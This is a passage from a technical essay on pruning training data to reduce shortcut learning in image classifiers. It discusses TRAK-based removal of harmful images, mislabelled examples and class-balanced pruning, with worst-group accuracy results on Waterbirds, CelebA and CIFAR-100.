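Groups with higher losses get larger weights. If two groups have losses of 2 and 0.2, their weights are 0.86 and 0.14. An image that lowers the margin by 0.5 in the first group and raises it by 1 in the second then scores about −0.29. Jain and colleagues remove all images with negative scores and train again.

This avoids the main weakness of pruning by difficulty, which doesn't distinguish a waterbird on land from a blurred waterbird on water. Jain and colleagues score images by their contribution to a failing group, such as waterbirds on land, and these two images would usually get scores with opposite signs. The method can therefore remove hard carriers and keep hard exceptions even when the spurious signal is strong.

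Difficulty still plays a part. Jain and colleagues estimate the contributions with TRAK, which compares the gradients of training and validation images. A training image's contribution in TRAK is proportional to its residual, so an image that the network already fits well usually has little estimated effect. The formula printed in their paper uses the validation image's residual instead, which appears to be a mistake.

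They tested the method on four tasks, using group labels only for the validation set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.9% to 87.2% on Waterbirds, from 67.2% to 76.0% on MultiNLI and from 45.9% to 90.0% on CelebA hair colour. The fourth task was to classify CelebA faces as young or old, after training on a set where most young people were women and most old people were men. Removing the most harmful images from that set raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6%.

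The age data had 40,000 images that followed the shortcut and 10,000 exceptions, so balancing the two groups by random removal would have meant removing 30,000 images. Jain and colleagues needed to remove only about 10,000. This independently supports the idea that some carriers do much more harm than others. But the harm was less concentrated than in the eyeglasses experiment, since 10,000 images are a fifth of the dataset.

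The most harmful groups they found within the majority fit the account of hard carriers. These groups included people labelled young who had grey hair and people labelled old who had bushy eyebrows or a five o'clock shadow. A young woman with grey hair follows the link between youth and women, but her hair suggests that she is old. The network can therefore reduce its error on her photograph by relying on gender. Removing all images in the five most harmful groups raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%. Many images in these groups were also mislabelled, with some confusion between platinum blond and grey hair.

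The method takes a lot of compute because TRAK typically uses 100 networks, each trained on half of the data. Jain and colleagues also tested a version that finds the failing group automatically from patterns in the estimated contributions. It reached 76.0% on the age task and 81.0% on Waterbirds. For MultiNLI, they chose the relevant pattern by inspection, so that result still depended on knowing about negation words.

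### Wrong labels

Pruning the hardest images can help simply because many of them are mislabelled. Freese and Theunissen gave 30% of the training examples random wrong labels, then removed the examples with the highest EL2N scores first. Most of the examples this removed were mislabelled. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it worked almost as well as pruning with perfect knowledge of which labels were wrong. The usual order, which removes easy examples first, left the mislabelled ones until last, and accuracy fell sharply.

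This matters for the eyeglasses experiment because a woman with eyeglasses labelled "male" would be a hard carrier, much like a mislabelled photograph with the line. If the hardest 10% of carriers included many such images, removing that 10% would show that mislabelled carriers caused the shortcut, but would provide less evidence about men whose faces are hard to classify.

CelebA's gender labels probably contain much less noise than a dataset with 30% random labels, so the finding can't be used to estimate how many of the removed men were mislabeled. Inspecting the 50 to 250 hardest carriers would show how many were. Correcting any wrong labels and retraining would then show whether the remaining hard carriers still cause the errors.

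### The value of rare examples

Some hard images are correctly labelled but show something rare. Feldman and Zhang (2020) argued that natural data have a long tail of unusual cases, such as an animal in an odd pose, each with only a few training examples. A network may have to memorise those examples to recognise similar images later. In their ImageNet experiment, removing the most memorised images lowered test accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points more than removing the same number at random.

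That difference is small, but an average shows little about who is affected. If a rare type makes up 0.1% of the test images, failing to recognise any of them lowers average accuracy by only 0.1 points. The 0.8-point difference is also not a direct estimate of the accuracy lost by pruning with EL2N, because Feldman and Zhang chose the images by their memorisation scores.

Accuracy on hard classes can suffer in a similar way. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DRoP*, found that common pruning methods can leave some classes with very low accuracy while average accuracy remains high. One method removed entire classes when it reduced CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, to a tenth of its size. They propose keeping more images from the classes on which a first network makes more errors. Within each class, they choose the images at random:

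share of class k to keep ∝ 1 − accuracy on class k

Suppose two classes have 1,000 images each, with accuracies of 90% and 60%, and we want to keep half of all the images. The method keeps 200 from the easier class and 800 from the harder one. When Vysogorets and colleagues removed half of CIFAR-100 this way, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points.

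They also analysed a simple model in which one number describes each example and the two classes form bell curves with standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁. The two error rates are equal, and the worst one is as low as possible, when the class sizes satisfy

n₀/n₁ = σ₀/σ₁

The more varied class needs more examples. With means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, equal class sizes give error rates of 4.8% and 12.1%. Keeping half as many examples of the less varied class makes both rates 9.1%. This assumes that examples are selected at random within each class. Removing the most typical examples instead leaves the boundary close to where it was, even if more of them come from the easier class.

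Mulchandani and Kim remove the same share of the hardest images from every class, so the most difficult class doesn't lose more than the others. The DRoP results suggest that even an equal share may be too much for a class that needs all its varied examples. These results don't show whether hard examples with a spurious feature cause shortcuts, because a class can have low accuracy without any spurious feature. On Waterbirds, the DRoP proportions improved worst-group accuracy, whether images within each class were selected randomly or by EL2N.

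In the eyeglasses task, any loss of accuracy is most likely to affect men who resemble those removed, such as men with eyeglasses photographed in profile or poor light. Overall test accuracy would hardly change if the network became worse at recognising them. Measuring accuracy on the removed photographs would give a first estimate of this loss, since the new network has not trained on them. If more data can be collected, photographs of women with eyeglasses would provide counterexamples to the shortcut without removing any valid image of a man.
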